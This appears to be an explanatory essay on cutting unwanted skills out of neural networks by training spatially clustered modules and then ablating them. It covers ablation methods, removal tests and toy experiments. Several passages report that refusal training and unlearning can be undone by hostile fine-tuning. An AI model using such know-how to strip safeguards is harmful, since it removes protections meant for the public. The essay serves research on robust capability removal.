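# Removing a skill from a neural network by cutting out a spatially localized module

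## What it means to cut a skill out of a network

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples how to turn an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It is made up of many units, each of which takes numbers from other units, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number. The units are arranged in layers, and those in the layers between the input and the output are called hidden units. During training, an algorithm measures how wrong the network's answers are (the loss), adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this thousands or millions of times.

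A network usually learns many skills this way. A skill here means the ability to perform one type of task, which much of the literature calls a "capability". A developer may want a model to know less about making biological weapons, for example, though that knowledge overlaps with the knowledge used to make vaccines. Cutting a skill out means disabling the units or weights it depends on, so that the network loses that skill and keeps the others. This is hard because the training loss depends only on the network's answers, so ordinary training doesn't control which units do what. The units behind one skill may be scattered among the units behind all the rest.

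### The proposal

One way around the obstacle is to make the network tidier while it trains. The proposal has three steps:

1. Train the network so that units that work together end up close together. Each unit gets a position in space, and the loss gets an extra term, a penalty, which grows with the size of each weight and with the distance between the two units it joins. Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced in *Seeing is Believing* (2023), works like this.
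2. Find the cluster that serves the unwanted skill, for instance by disabling clusters one at a time and recording which skill suffers.
3. Delete that cluster.

The training examples don't need skill labels, which are used only in step 2 to find the cluster. Gradient routing, the main alternative, uses labels during training to decide in advance where a skill will sit. Liu and colleagues wanted networks that people could read more easily, and removing skills is a further use of the same idea. Removing a skill this way assumes that units close together also do one job. The training method does not guarantee this, because its penalty favors short connections and has no term for skills.

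### Why delete a skill when one could train it away

The standard way to deal with an unwanted skill is refusal training, which rewards a model for declining certain requests. This changes which requests the model answers but leaves the skill in place, as Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Evidence from OpenAI supports this. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reduced the refusal rate of gpt-oss, the company's downloadable model, to nearly zero while preserving its general capabilities. The released version had scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer.

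Unlearning means training a model further, after ordinary training, to make it worse at the unwanted skill. Someone else can easily reverse this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished network a little more on a small set of examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that it has been hard to make safeguards added after training withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. For comparison, the paper reports on 6.9-billion-parameter language models trained from scratch on data without text on dual-use biology. Those models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of such fine-tuning (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training from scratch without data on the unwanted skill is called data filtering, and it is the usual standard for judging removal.

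More recent results are consistent with this. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. They then measured how much medical text it took to bring the model's loss on such text back to that of an unfiltered model. The filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens. Adding RMU, a widely used unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representation of a topic, raised the figure only to 0.15 million. They did not run RMU on an unfiltered model, so this small increase shows only what RMU adds to filtering. Suppressing medical knowledge throughout training, in addition to filtering, raised the figure to 2.09 million.

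Newer unlearning methods still have this problem. *BLADE* (2026) presents one such method and reports that a single pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten material weakens it too. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned models that recover forgotten material even when the fine-tuning text is harmless and does not contain it.

No method makes a skill impossible to regain. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only make this harder. Deletion seems a good way to do so, because an attacker cannot switch a missing part back on and has to train a replacement. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Gradient Routing*, where robust unlearning requires that the network lack the internal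 machinery for a task, not just perform poorly on it.

But deletion does not automatically have this property. Cloud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models relearned a concept very quickly after losing the parts associated with it. They suggest this happened because finding exactly the right parts after training is very hard. If they are right, the problem is locating the skill, and spatial training has to solve it by arranging the network so that whoever does the cutting can tell where the skill begins and ends.

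### Three ways to disable a unit

In ablation, researchers disable chosen units or weights and measure what the network can still do. Different ways of disabling a unit give different results.

A hidden unit's output on an input $x$ is $\mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is its average output over many inputs and $\delta(x)$ is the difference from that average.

- Zero ablation sets the output to 0. This removes the average as well as the variation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for the attention heads of language models, which are larger components than single units.
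- Mean ablation sets the output to $\mu$. The unit still contributes its usual amount but no longer responds to the input.
- Counterfactual ablation sets the output to $\mu + \delta(x')$, where $x'$ is a similar input with a different correct answer. While the network works on 132 − 129, say, the unit supplies the value it would have had for 130 − 129.

Zero ablation is the closest to literal deletion, but it can also do damage that has little to do with the skill, because later layers have adapted to receiving something near $\mu$ and now receive zero. Mean ablation is less damaging, and a developer could make it permanent by adding the constant to the next layer. Counterfactual ablation requires a matched partner for every input, so it is useful only for measurement and not for releasing a network with the skill removed.

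The choice of ablation method can change the size of the measured effect as much as fivefold. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared counterfactual, mean and zero ablation on the same units of a 32-billion-parameter language model. The researchers disabled the 0.1% of units that mattered most for one task and measured accuracy on related tasks. In formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), accuracy fell by 32.9 percentage points under counterfactual ablation, 8.0 under mean ablation and 6.2 under zero ablation. For language tasks, the drops were 19.6, 6.2 and 8.5, so mean ablation had a larger effect than zero ablation in formal reasoning but a smaller one in language. With all three methods, accuracy fell more on related tasks than on unrelated ones. Han and colleagues attribute the large counterfactual drops to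 the substituted values, which push the model towards a wrong answer, whereas a zero or an average only removes information. A large counterfactual effect is therefore good evidence that units take part in a skill, but weaker evidence that deleting them would remove it.

Ablating a single component can also make an important part look dispensable, because backup components may take over some of its work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a search for such backups in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Ranking components by the effect of disabling each one alone gave a score of 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

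### Four tests of a removal

A low score on the unwanted skill is the easiest result to get and proves little by itself. A convincing removal passes four tests:

1. Forget test: the network fails on the forget set, which is data that exercise the unwanted skill.
2. Retain test: the network does as well as before on the retain set, which is data that exercise the skills worth keeping.
3. Relearning test: the skill does not come back quickly when someone briefly retrains the network on forget data.
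4. Control test: deleting an equal number of other units does not have the same effect.

Data filtering, which means training a network without the forget data, provides a baseline for both "fails" and "quickly". The filtered network still gets some score on the forget set, if only by guessing, and it learns the skill at some speed once it gets examples. A good ablation should leave a network that resembles this one in both respects. If a little retraining brings the skill back much faster than the filtered network learns it, the ablation probably suppressed the skill without removing what underlies it. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this explanation for rapid recovery.

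Every network in a comparison has to get the same amount of retraining. Roland and colleagues use 512 text sequences, about half a million tokens, and warn that with substantially more data even filtered models should partly recover. Raw numbers from different studies are not directly comparable. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after 0.10 million tokens, while those of O'Brien and colleagues resisted 300 million, but the models differed in size and the studies covered different subject matter. One measured loss on medical text, while the other used questions about hazardous biology.

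The control test checks whether the unwanted skill got worse only because so much was cut, since any network gets worse if it loses enough units. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared each ablation with a random one, matched in the number and type of components. In five language models, removing the large components that mattered for a task usually hurt that task more than removing random ones. But removing the components found for a different task did nearly as much harm. The difference was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how Li and Subramani had picked the components. For individual hidden units, it was 29.4 and 26.8 points. A set of parts can therefore pass the control test because every task depends on it, and the retain test is needed to detect this.

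Removing the same number of units can also disturb a network by different amounts. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, built a stricter control for an image classifier. They replaced one block's output with its average, which is ordinary mean ablation, and measured the size of the change at that point. Then they applied a shuffled change of exactly the same size at the same place, unrelated to what the block had computed. In the smallest version of MambaVision, the shuffled change did almost the same damage. The difference averaged under 0.05 of a percentage point across blocks, though ablating a block did little damage in either case, about a third of a point. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, the real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled change, so the control can detect a block whose content matters.

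Training with a length penalty drives many weights towards zero and leaves many units idle. On one toy problem, Liu and colleagues' network finished training with only six useful hidden units. Removing random units from a network like that would mostly remove idle ones and do no harm, so almost any working cluster would seem unusually important by comparison. A fair control removes active units or, better, another cluster of about the same size.

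### An invented example

A hypothetical network with 200 active hidden units has learned two skills, adding numbers and alphabetizing words. It answers multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing scores 25%. Someone tries three ablations to remove addition. All the scores are made up and are percentages of correct answers.

| Network | Addition | Sorting | Addition after brief retraining | Addition if as many other units go instead |
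|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96 | 95 | – | – |
| Trained without addition | 25 | 95 | 40 | – |
| Ablation A, 20 units | 26 | 94 | 42 | 93 |
| Ablation B, 90 units | 27 | 29 | 41 | 28 |
| Ablation C, 20 units | 26 | 94 | 91 | 93 |

Ablation A passes all four tests. Addition accuracy falls to chance, sorting still works, and the network relearns addition about as slowly as the network that had never learned it. Deleting 20 other units has little effect.

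Ablation B destroys the network's ability to sort as well as its ability to add, and deleting 90 other units would have destroyed addition too. These results are therefore no evidence that the 90 units it deleted had any special connection with addition.

Ablation C has the same first two scores as ablation A and also passes the control test, so an experimenter needs the relearning test to tell them apart. If the 20 units removed in ablation C only carried the finished sum to the output, and all the units that compute the sum remain, brief retraining only has to connect those units to the output by another route. Addition then returns to 91%.

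## How a connection-length penalty produces clusters

### Why an ordinary network has no reason to cluster

In an ordinary network, a hidden unit has no location. The order in which diagrams show a layer's units is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves every output the same, because the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order.

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, express this for a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$. Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold the weights before and after the hidden layer, and $\sigma$ is the function that each hidden unit applies to its summed input. Reordering the units by a permutation $P$ replaces $W_1$ with $PW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2P^{-1}$, and the two changes cancel, so the network's output stays the same. A layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$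 orderings, and ordinary training doesn't favor any of them over the others.

The usual penalties are L1, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, and L2, which adds the sum of their squares. Neither sum depends on the order of the units. Liu and colleagues conjecture that this is why artificial networks are less modular than brains, where a longer connection takes more energy and space.

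The symmetry explains why related units don't end up side by side, but not why their wiring is mixed, since a network could have separate modules whose units are scattered along each layer. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) studied this mixing in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units on four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output. Four separate channels would have solved the task, but ordinary training produced solutions that mix the inputs and then unmix them.

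An L2 penalty doesn't help because it is no larger when a unit mixes inputs. For example, a unit with one input weight of 1 has the same sum of squared weights as a unit with two input weights of about 0.71 each. The sums of absolute values are 1 and 1.41, so L1 does penalize mixing. BIMT builds on L1, and some of the modularity in its networks comes from L1 alone.

### Positions and the loss

BIMT breaks the symmetry by giving each place in a layer fixed coordinates. In the simplest version the layers are parallel rows, a distance $y_*$ apart, and the $n_i$ units of layer $i$ are evenly spaced across a width $A$. Unit $j$ of layer $i$ sits at

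$$r_{ij} = (x_{ij},\, y_{ij}) = (A\,j/n_i,\; i\,y_*).$$

The connection from unit $j$ in one layer to unit $k$ in the next has a length equal to the sideways distance plus the distance between the rows:

$$d_{ijk} = |x_{i-1,j} - x_{ik}| + y_*.$$

The total loss is then

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\Big(\sum d_{ijk}\,|w_{ijk}| + \sum y_*\,|b_{ij}|\Big).$$

The first term, $\ell_{\text{pred}}$, is the ordinary prediction loss. Each weight $w$ adds its absolute value times the length of its connection to the penalty. Each bias $b$, a constant that a unit adds to its sum, adds its absolute value times $y_*$. The coefficient $\lambda$ scales the whole penalty.

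The width $A$ sets the strength of locality, which is the extra penalty on sideways connections. With $A = 0$, every connection has length $y_*$, and the penalty reduces to plain L1, which makes the network sparse (most weights close to zero) regardless of position. For tasks based on formulas, Liu and colleagues chose $A = 2$ and $y_* = 0.1$. The penalty per unit of weight is then 0.1 for a connection straight to the next row and about 2.1, or 21 times as much, for one that crosses the full width.

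This penalty pulls each weight towards zero with a force of $\lambda d$, however small the weight already is. A weight at zero stays there unless moving it would reduce the prediction loss at a rate above $\lambda d$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, that threshold is 0.001 for the shortest connections and 0.021 for the longest. Long connections therefore survive only if they reduce the loss a lot, and the network comes to compute mostly through short ones. On the formula tasks, Liu and colleagues held $\lambda$ at 0.001 for 5,000 steps, raised it to 0.01 for 10,000, and lowered it to 0.001 again for the last 5,000. The final stage presumably lets the surviving weights grow back after the heavier penalty has shrunk them.

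### Swapping units

Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights, is bad at moving units. Suppose hidden unit P is at the left edge of its row while its input and output are at the right edge, and hidden unit Q is at the right edge while its input and output are at the left. If all four connections have a weight of 1, the total penalty is 4 × 2.1 = 8.4. Swapping P and Q would reduce it to 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 without changing what the network computes. But making the swap through small weight changes would require weakening a working unit while building its replacement elsewhere, and predictions could get worse in the process.

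BIMT makes the trade directly. The symmetry that leaves an ordinary network without clusters is useful here, because it means that a swap never changes the network's answers. Every 200 training steps, the algorithm does the following in each layer:

1. It gives each unit an importance score, the sum of the absolute values of all its incoming and outgoing weights.
2. It selects the $k$ units with the highest scores ($k$ was 6 for the formula tasks and 30 for most others).
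3. For each selected unit, it works out how much the total connection cost would change if that unit traded places with each other unit in the layer. It then makes the best trade, provided that the trade lowers the cost.

The importance score depends only on the size of a unit's weights, so a high score doesn't tell anyone which skill the unit serves.

Swapping only reveals modules that already exist. *KAN 2.0* (2024) describes applying the same kind of swapping to networks after training. On a task with five separate outputs, each indicating whether two particular input bits differed, swapping sorted an ordinary network into visible modules. On a task that asked for the majority of three majority votes, the overall structure of an ordinary network stayed unclear with or without swapping. Tangled wiring has to be untangled during training, and in BIMT the penalty does this.

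There is also good evidence that sparsity alone doesn't produce spatial clusters. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks, whose hidden units feed their outputs back into the same layer, on 20 small cognitive tasks. The 400 hidden units were arranged on a square grid. The researchers grouped units with similar roles and counted the isolated ones, which had no group member among their eight neighbors. For comparison, they shuffled the positions of the important units 10,000 times. Networks trained with plain L1 or no penalty had about as many isolated units as the shuffled versions, while BIMT networks had significantly fewer.

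In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) let gradient descent move the units instead of swapping them. This works in their networks because distance determines how long a signal takes to arrive, so a unit's position affects the network's output. As they strengthened a length-weighted L1 penalty, structural modularity kept rising, whereas under plain L1 it peaked at a lower penalty strength.

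Swapping is harder in transformers, the type of network behind language models. Liu and colleagues applied BIMT to a two-layer transformer and found that units in an attention layer can swap only within their own attention head, although whole heads can also swap. Residual connections, which carry a running set of values past each layer, force all the layers on that path to share one ordering. The researchers also removed LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales activity, because it works against sparsity. Using BIMT on a large language model would require dealing with all of these issues.

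### A network that splits in two

The simplest case for deletion is a task that Liu and colleagues call "independence". The network receives four random numbers between −1 and 1 and has to compute

$$y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4), \qquad y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3.$$

BIMT produces a network with two parallel parts. One runs from $x_2$ and $x_4$ to $y_1$, and the other runs from $x_1$ and $x_3$ to $y_2$.

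Deleting the second part should leave $y_1$ intact, because $y_1$ depends only on $x_2$, $x_4$ and the weights in the first part. This conclusion comes from the wiring diagram rather than an ablation, since the paper's knockouts of whole modules are on modular addition. It holds exactly only if the two parts are completely separate. The diagrams draw each weight as a line whose thickness reflects its size, and Liu and colleagues note that very thin lines are invisible. There could therefore be faint connections between the two parts, though their effect is probably negligible.

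I don't think this counts for much as evidence about removing skills in general.

Liu and colleagues designed the task to be separable. Its two outputs share no inputs, so shared units would bring no benefit. Each output also has its own target during training, so anyone can tell what a part of the network does by tracing its connections. In contrast, the skills of a language model all use the same inputs and outputs.

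In another test problem, the targets are $x_1x_4 + x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_4 - x_2x_3$, and BIMT again produces two parallel modules. Each module probably computes one of the two products. If so, deleting either module would spoil both outputs, even if the modules look cleanly separated, because each output depends on both products.

### What the penalty costs

In the first version of their paper, Liu and colleagues report that BIMT lowered accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, from 98.5% to 98.0%, which means a third more errors. On the regression tasks, where the network predicts numbers, the loss rose by factors of about 1.3 to 11. Accuracy stayed at 100% on three easier tasks.

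The published version averages five runs and adds a comparison with plain L1. Average MNIST accuracy was 98.5% with no penalty, 98.4% with L1 and 98.2% with BIMT. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The table gives the regression results, with each loss as a multiple of the loss without a penalty. It also gives structural modularity by Newman's measure, which is the share of connections within groups minus the share expected if the same units were wired at random.

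| Task | Loss, L1 | Loss, BIMT | Modularity, no penalty | Modularity, L1 | Modularity, BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 |
| Shared features | 1.1 | 7.3 | 0.151 | 0.456 | 0.543 |
| Nested formula | 1.5 | 10.8 | 0.145 | 0.328 | 0.392 |
| Regression from an example (transformer) | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.161 |

L1 alone accounts for about four-fifths of the rise in modularity on the independence task but less than a fifth on MNIST, where modularity was 0.073 with no penalty, 0.099 with L1 and 0.238 with BIMT. So the length term seems to matter more when the task is harder to split into separate parts.

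BIMT makes networks both sparser and more modular, and Liu and colleagues told a reviewer that they could not say which of these causes the loss of performance. The low losses under plain L1 suggest that networks can become sparser without performing much worse, but the L1 networks may have kept more of their connections.

In *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025) offer a better-controlled comparison, because their recurrent networks had the same number of connections with and without a length penalty. A moderate penalty raised accuracy and a strong one lowered it. Shortening connections therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least in small networks that are already sparse.

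Any drop in performance caused by the connection-length penalty affects every skill before any module is removed. A fair test of the retained skills would therefore compare the final network with one trained without the penalty, as well as with the BIMT network before the cut.

Liu and colleagues tested only small problems. Every experiment ran on a laptop-class processor in two hours or less, and they list toy scale as the first limitation of their work. They also found that on modular addition, adding random noise of size $10^{-6}$ to the starting weights noticeably changed the final wiring, although the general shape was similar. Anyone who wants to delete a cluster therefore has to locate it again in each newly trained network. One reviewer expected this variation to increase with network size.

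### From a cluster to a deletion

BIMT produces weights but doesn't identify the clusters in them, so someone who wants to remove a skill still has to draw a boundary around a cluster and find out which skill it serves.

People can draw module boundaries by eye in a toy network, but larger networks need an algorithm. Zhang and colleagues used the Louvain method, which searches for the grouping of units with the highest modularity. It found four distinct modules in a network of 131 hidden units trained with a wiring cost. Without that cost, the best grouping had more modules, and they were indistinct. Qian and colleagues instead compared units by the inputs they receive and built a matrix from the similarities. The number of eigenvalues close to zero gives the number of groups, so a clean solution to their four-function task should have four such eigenvalues.

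Neither method needs skill labels, but the best division of the wiring may not be the one a developer wants. On the independence task, the average score on Newman's measure was 0.581. The measure can't exceed $1 - 1/c$ with $c$ groups, or 0.5 with two, so the grouping in at least some runs must have had three or more groups, though the task has only two outputs. This is plausibly because the network can compute $x_2^2$ and $\sin(\pi x_4)$ separately and combine them only at the output, which would split the wiring for $y_1$ into pieces. Deleting one piece would damage $y_1$ without removing all the wiring that computes it.

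Boundaries can also cut through important connections. In *Growing Brains*, connections mostly weakened with distance, but a second group of fairly strong connections spanned a distance of about 0.6 on a grid with sides of length 1. The researchers think these probably link different modules. A unit at the end of such a link sits in one cluster but may also contribute to what another computes.

Matching clusters to skills takes labelled data, and researchers have used it in several ways:

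- Zhang and colleagues disabled each module in turn and measured accuracy separately on seven categories of human activity, such as walking and falling.
- In *Growing Brains*, the researchers measured how much each unit's activity varied during each of the 20 tasks, then grouped units with similar profiles.
- Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for units that detect closed loops in handwritten digits. The test used pairs such as 8 and 3, which differ mainly in their loops. Nainani copied one unit's value at a time from the network's run on the 8 into its run on the 3, and ranked units by how close this brought the output to the output for the 8.

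Each method requires someone to know which examples exercise which skill, though BIMT needs this knowledge only after training. Nainani's method also ranks individual units and keeps a preset number of them, so the units it keeps may not match any cluster.

If labels are necessary anyway, one could skip the spatial training and use the labels to search an ordinary network. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) did this in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, using recurrent networks trained on several tasks. They scored how much disabling each of two parts harmed its own task and spared the other task. In one type of network, the best division into sets of units scored 0.08, but the score rose to 0.47 when each part could be a combination of activity across many units. The two tasks were therefore fairly separable, but no set of units could be deleted to remove one and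 spare the other.

Spatial training could provide a short list of candidate modules to remove. There are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 units out of 100, but a network with four clusters has four obvious candidates. Nobody tests every subset in practice, but testing a short list takes fewer labelled examples and makes it less likely that a set of units will look specific to the skill by chance. This helps only if the skill occupies a cluster of its own. If the skill is spread over three clusters, or shares one with a skill worth keeping, labelled tests can reveal the problem, but the spatial map doesn't show a better place to cut.

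## Ablations in networks trained with a length penalty

### One skill in three clusters

Liu and colleagues deleted whole clusters in only one experiment, and the skill was spread over three of them. The task was addition modulo 59, which works like addition on a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 gives 11. The network turns each of the two numbers into a list of 32 values, passes both lists through two hidden layers and picks one of 59 answers. Trained with BIMT, it reached 100% accuracy. The final wiring looked like a tree with three roots, each a separate cluster.

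Removing cluster A cut accuracy to 15.25%. The network scored 29.33% without B and 33.67% without C. Chance is 1/59, or about 1.7%, and even the worst of these networks scored about nine times that, so no single deletion passes the forget test.

Liu and colleagues compare the clusters to voters in a majority vote who correct each other's errors. A literal majority vote doesn't fit the numbers well. If each cluster could solve the problem alone, the two survivors would usually still agree on the right answer. It seems more likely that each cluster gives a score to every possible answer and the network adds up the scores. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis by Neel Nanda and others, who found that ordinary networks do modular addition with trigonometric identities. In a solution of that kind, one part of the network gives the answer $c$ a score proportional to

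$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{59}\right),$$

where $k$ is a whole number that differs from part to part. The right answer scores 1. But for any $k$, two wrong answers score $\cos(2\pi/59)$, which is about 0.994, so one part alone hardly separates the right answer from its closest rivals. A part with a different $k$ has different close rivals, and the sum of the scores has a clearer winner. Clusters A and B do arrange the 59 numbers in circles, as this account requires, while C arranges them in a three-dimensional bow tie. Liu and colleagues did not check whether the clusters' scores follow the formula.

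Whichever account is right, removing modular addition would probably require deleting all three clusters, and the network contains nothing else. The experiment therefore can't show whether deletion spares other skills. Liu and colleagues also did not retrain the damaged networks. The two remaining clusters would presumably give retraining a good start.

### Networks with no spare parts

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a network to separate points from two interlocking crescents, a standard test called "two moons". The trained network had six useful hidden units. They set one weight at a time to zero and redrew the boundary between the classes. Each deletion distorted the boundary enough to misclassify some points. This is expected in such a small network, and it means that deleting a different weight can't serve as a control, because that does harm too.

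Midway through training, the outputs for both classes had working connections. From about step 3,000, the network lost the connections to the second class's output, until every useful unit fed the output for the first. The finished network assigns a point to the second class when the evidence for the first is weak. One score is enough to choose between two classes, and the length penalty favors shorter wiring. No cluster is responsible for recognizing the second class's crescent, so that ability can't be removed by cutting out a cluster.

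Liu and colleagues' small transformer raises a different problem, because the units behind one skill may be far apart and may duplicate each other. The transformer is given one example of a multiplication, $x_1$ and $wx_1$, followed by a new number $x$, and has to output $wx$. It therefore has to infer $w$, which changes from case to case. Several units in one of its last layers were correlated with $w$, but none determined it alone. Units 8 and 9 encoded it jointly, and so did units 11 and 19. Liu and colleagues examined these units' activity but did not delete any of them. If the numbers give positions along the row of 32, units 8 and 9 are neighbors, but 11 and 19 are a quarter of the row apart. Deleting one pair might also leave the other still supplying $w$.

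### Different clusters in each training run

The knockouts on modular addition come from one trained network, and another network would have different clusters. The noise of size $10^{-6}$ changed the wiring mainly in the later layers, and the clusters stayed mostly in the same places. Changing the random seed, which sets all the starting weights, had a larger effect, producing a variety of cluster patterns. The number of clusters was usually odd, which Liu and colleagues take as support for the voting interpretation. They conjecture that training passes through many branching points, where a tiny difference can lead to another solution.

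This variation forces a developer to locate the clusters again after every training run. It also limits what one set of knockouts can show, since a network with five clusters might lose less from each deletion than a network with three. In the published version, Liu and colleagues name this sensitivity as one of their two major concerns, along with scale. They say researchers first need theory to tell whether two differently wired networks differ in substance or only superficially.

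### Clusters that follow shared subtasks

The recurrent networks in *Growing Brains* are closer to what a developer would face, because one hidden layer has to support 20 skills. About 100 of the 400 hidden units were important after training, and those with similar roles formed compact clusters. Liu and colleagues found similar clustering with a harder set of 84 tasks.

But these patches don't correspond to single tasks. The 20 tasks come in families built from a common pool of subtasks, and the paper describes the best solution as one in which clusters specialize in subtasks and many tasks share them. If one cluster keeps a direction in memory during a delay, for example, deleting it would harm every task with a delay, so a developer who wanted to remove only one of those tasks would fail the retain test.

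The hidden layer may contain little that belongs to one task alone, but the network also receives an input that indicates which of the 20 tasks to perform. Cutting one task's input line would probably disable that task and spare the others. However, all of the task's subtasks would remain, and a little retraining could reconnect them. Liu and colleagues report no deletions in these networks, so the effects of cutting part of the hidden layer or an input line are unknown.

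### Keeping a circuit and deleting the rest

Nainani kept a small part of the network and discarded everything else, which is the opposite of a removal test. Nainani compared five ways of training a handwritten-digit classifier: no penalty, L1, L1 with distances, L1 with swapping, and full BIMT. In each network, Nainani looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that can produce some behavior without the rest. One circuit was for detecting closed loops and another for straight lines. Nainani measured how far each circuit's output scores were from the full network's.

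For loops, the average gap was 1.27 with BIMT, 2.34 with L1 and 8.94 with no penalty. On images of 3s and 8s, the BIMT circuit was right 97.04% of the time and the L1 circuit 96.08%. For straight lines, the gaps were 1.33 with BIMT and 1.38 with L1, a difference much smaller than the margin of error of about 0.3. These margins come from resampling the images 50 times on one network per method, so they leave out the variation between training runs, which is considerable for BIMT. BIMT networks also have fewer active units, so a circuit of fixed size includes a larger share of them, which may explain part of BIMT's advantage.

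These results show that the chosen units are nearly sufficient for the behavior. But deleting them removes the behavior only if they are also necessary, and they may not be, because other units may be able to do the same job. To test removal, Nainani would have had to delete the loop circuit, then check whether the network confused 8s with 3s and whether it still recognized digits without loops.

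A more recent study comes closer to removal, though it uses no length penalty. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 units to calculate $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ at once. They silenced each weight in turn and measured how much each calculation's output changed. For each calculation, they then kept the weights with the largest effects on it, up to a quarter of the total, and silenced the rest. With a strong enough L1 penalty, the selected calculation stayed close to its original accuracy and the others got worse.

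Shi and colleagues also kept the weights for several calculations at once. Keeping the weights for four of them amounts to removing the fifth. The omitted calculations did worse than the ones they kept, but the gap was sometimes small, especially when omitted and kept calculations overlapped. Even a large drop could be misleading, because each calculation has its own output units and the silenced weights include connections to them. The hidden layers may still compute an omitted calculation, as in ablation C of the invented example.

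The separation was mostly near the output. Shi and colleagues scored how concentrated each weight's influence was on one calculation. In the weights leading into the last hidden layer, the median score was 0.88 with a strong penalty and 0.28 with none, while the first layer's weights stayed much less specialized. Plain sparsity can therefore separate skills in the later layers without giving any unit a position. But the selected weights may lie anywhere in the layer, and finding them required testing every weight on every calculation. A length penalty could still help by making the separate parts easier to find.

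### Disabling modules in a navigation agent

The closest thing to a full removal test is in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle trained agents to navigate small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to reach the correct one of two keys on a 4-by-4 grid. In another, it has to reach a goal in a 3-by-3-by-2 space while avoiding moving obstacles. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the average reward is the success rate.

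The networks had two hidden layers of 32 units. Soligo and colleagues used distance-weighted penalties and unit swapping much as in BIMT, but their penalty grew with the logarithm of weight times distance, which pushes small weights to zero more strongly. They then removed the smallest weights and trained the networks a while longer without the penalty. They found the modules with a modified version of the Louvain method, which used the wiring and the correlations between units' activities and needed no labels. In the two-key world, they found one module for up/down movement and another for left/right. In the three-dimensional world, they found one for each axis.

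Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by replacing all its parameters with −50, then ran the agent for 10,000 episodes. The table gives the results for one three-dimensional network, whose success rate was 77% when intact.

| Disabled module | Share of moves along that axis, before | Share after | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward/backward | 36% | 6% | 40% |
| Left/right | 43% | 6% | 45% |
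| Up/down | 21% | 6% | 53% |

Disabling each module suppressed a different kind of movement, so the modules serve as controls for one another. This is the strongest part of the evidence, because if cutting any large part of the network caused only general damage, the three rows would show the same pattern of moves. Soligo and colleagues did not disable random active units for comparison.

The separation was less clean with a weaker penalty. In one such network in the two-key world, disabling the first module reduced up/down moves from 50% to 5% of the total. Disabling the second reduced left/right moves only from 50% to 28%, yet the success rate fell from 99% to 16%.

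In the worlds with obstacles, removing a module did not raise the share of moves that ended in failure, and Soligo and colleagues conclude that the modules for the other axes kept their decision-making ability. But the damaged agents made many more moves per episode. The published figures imply that an intact agent in the three-dimensional world finished an episode in fewer than three moves on average, while one without its forward/backward module took about 25. The share of episodes that ended in failure rose from 23% to 60%.

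This increase could occur even if the other two modules were undamaged. An agent that rarely moves forward can't easily reach a goal in front of it, and meanwhile it stays among the moving obstacles. The overall success rate therefore depends on both the lost skill and the kept ones. A proper retain test would use only episodes in which the goal is already level with the agent on the disabled axis.

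The forget test is also weaker than the table suggests. Setting parameters to −50 probably drives the scores for the affected moves far down, so the agent avoids them, whereas if the module were deleted, the agent might make those moves at random. A drop in frequency therefore shows that the module controls those moves, but not that the agent has forgotten how to use them. In the two-key world, when a strongly penalized agent's up/down moves ended an episode, they succeeded 37 times for every failure. After Soligo and colleagues disabled the up/down module, the agent seldom moved up or down, but when such a move ended an episode, it still succeeded nine times for every failure. They did not retrain any of the damaged agents, so it is unknown how fast the movement would come back with retraining.

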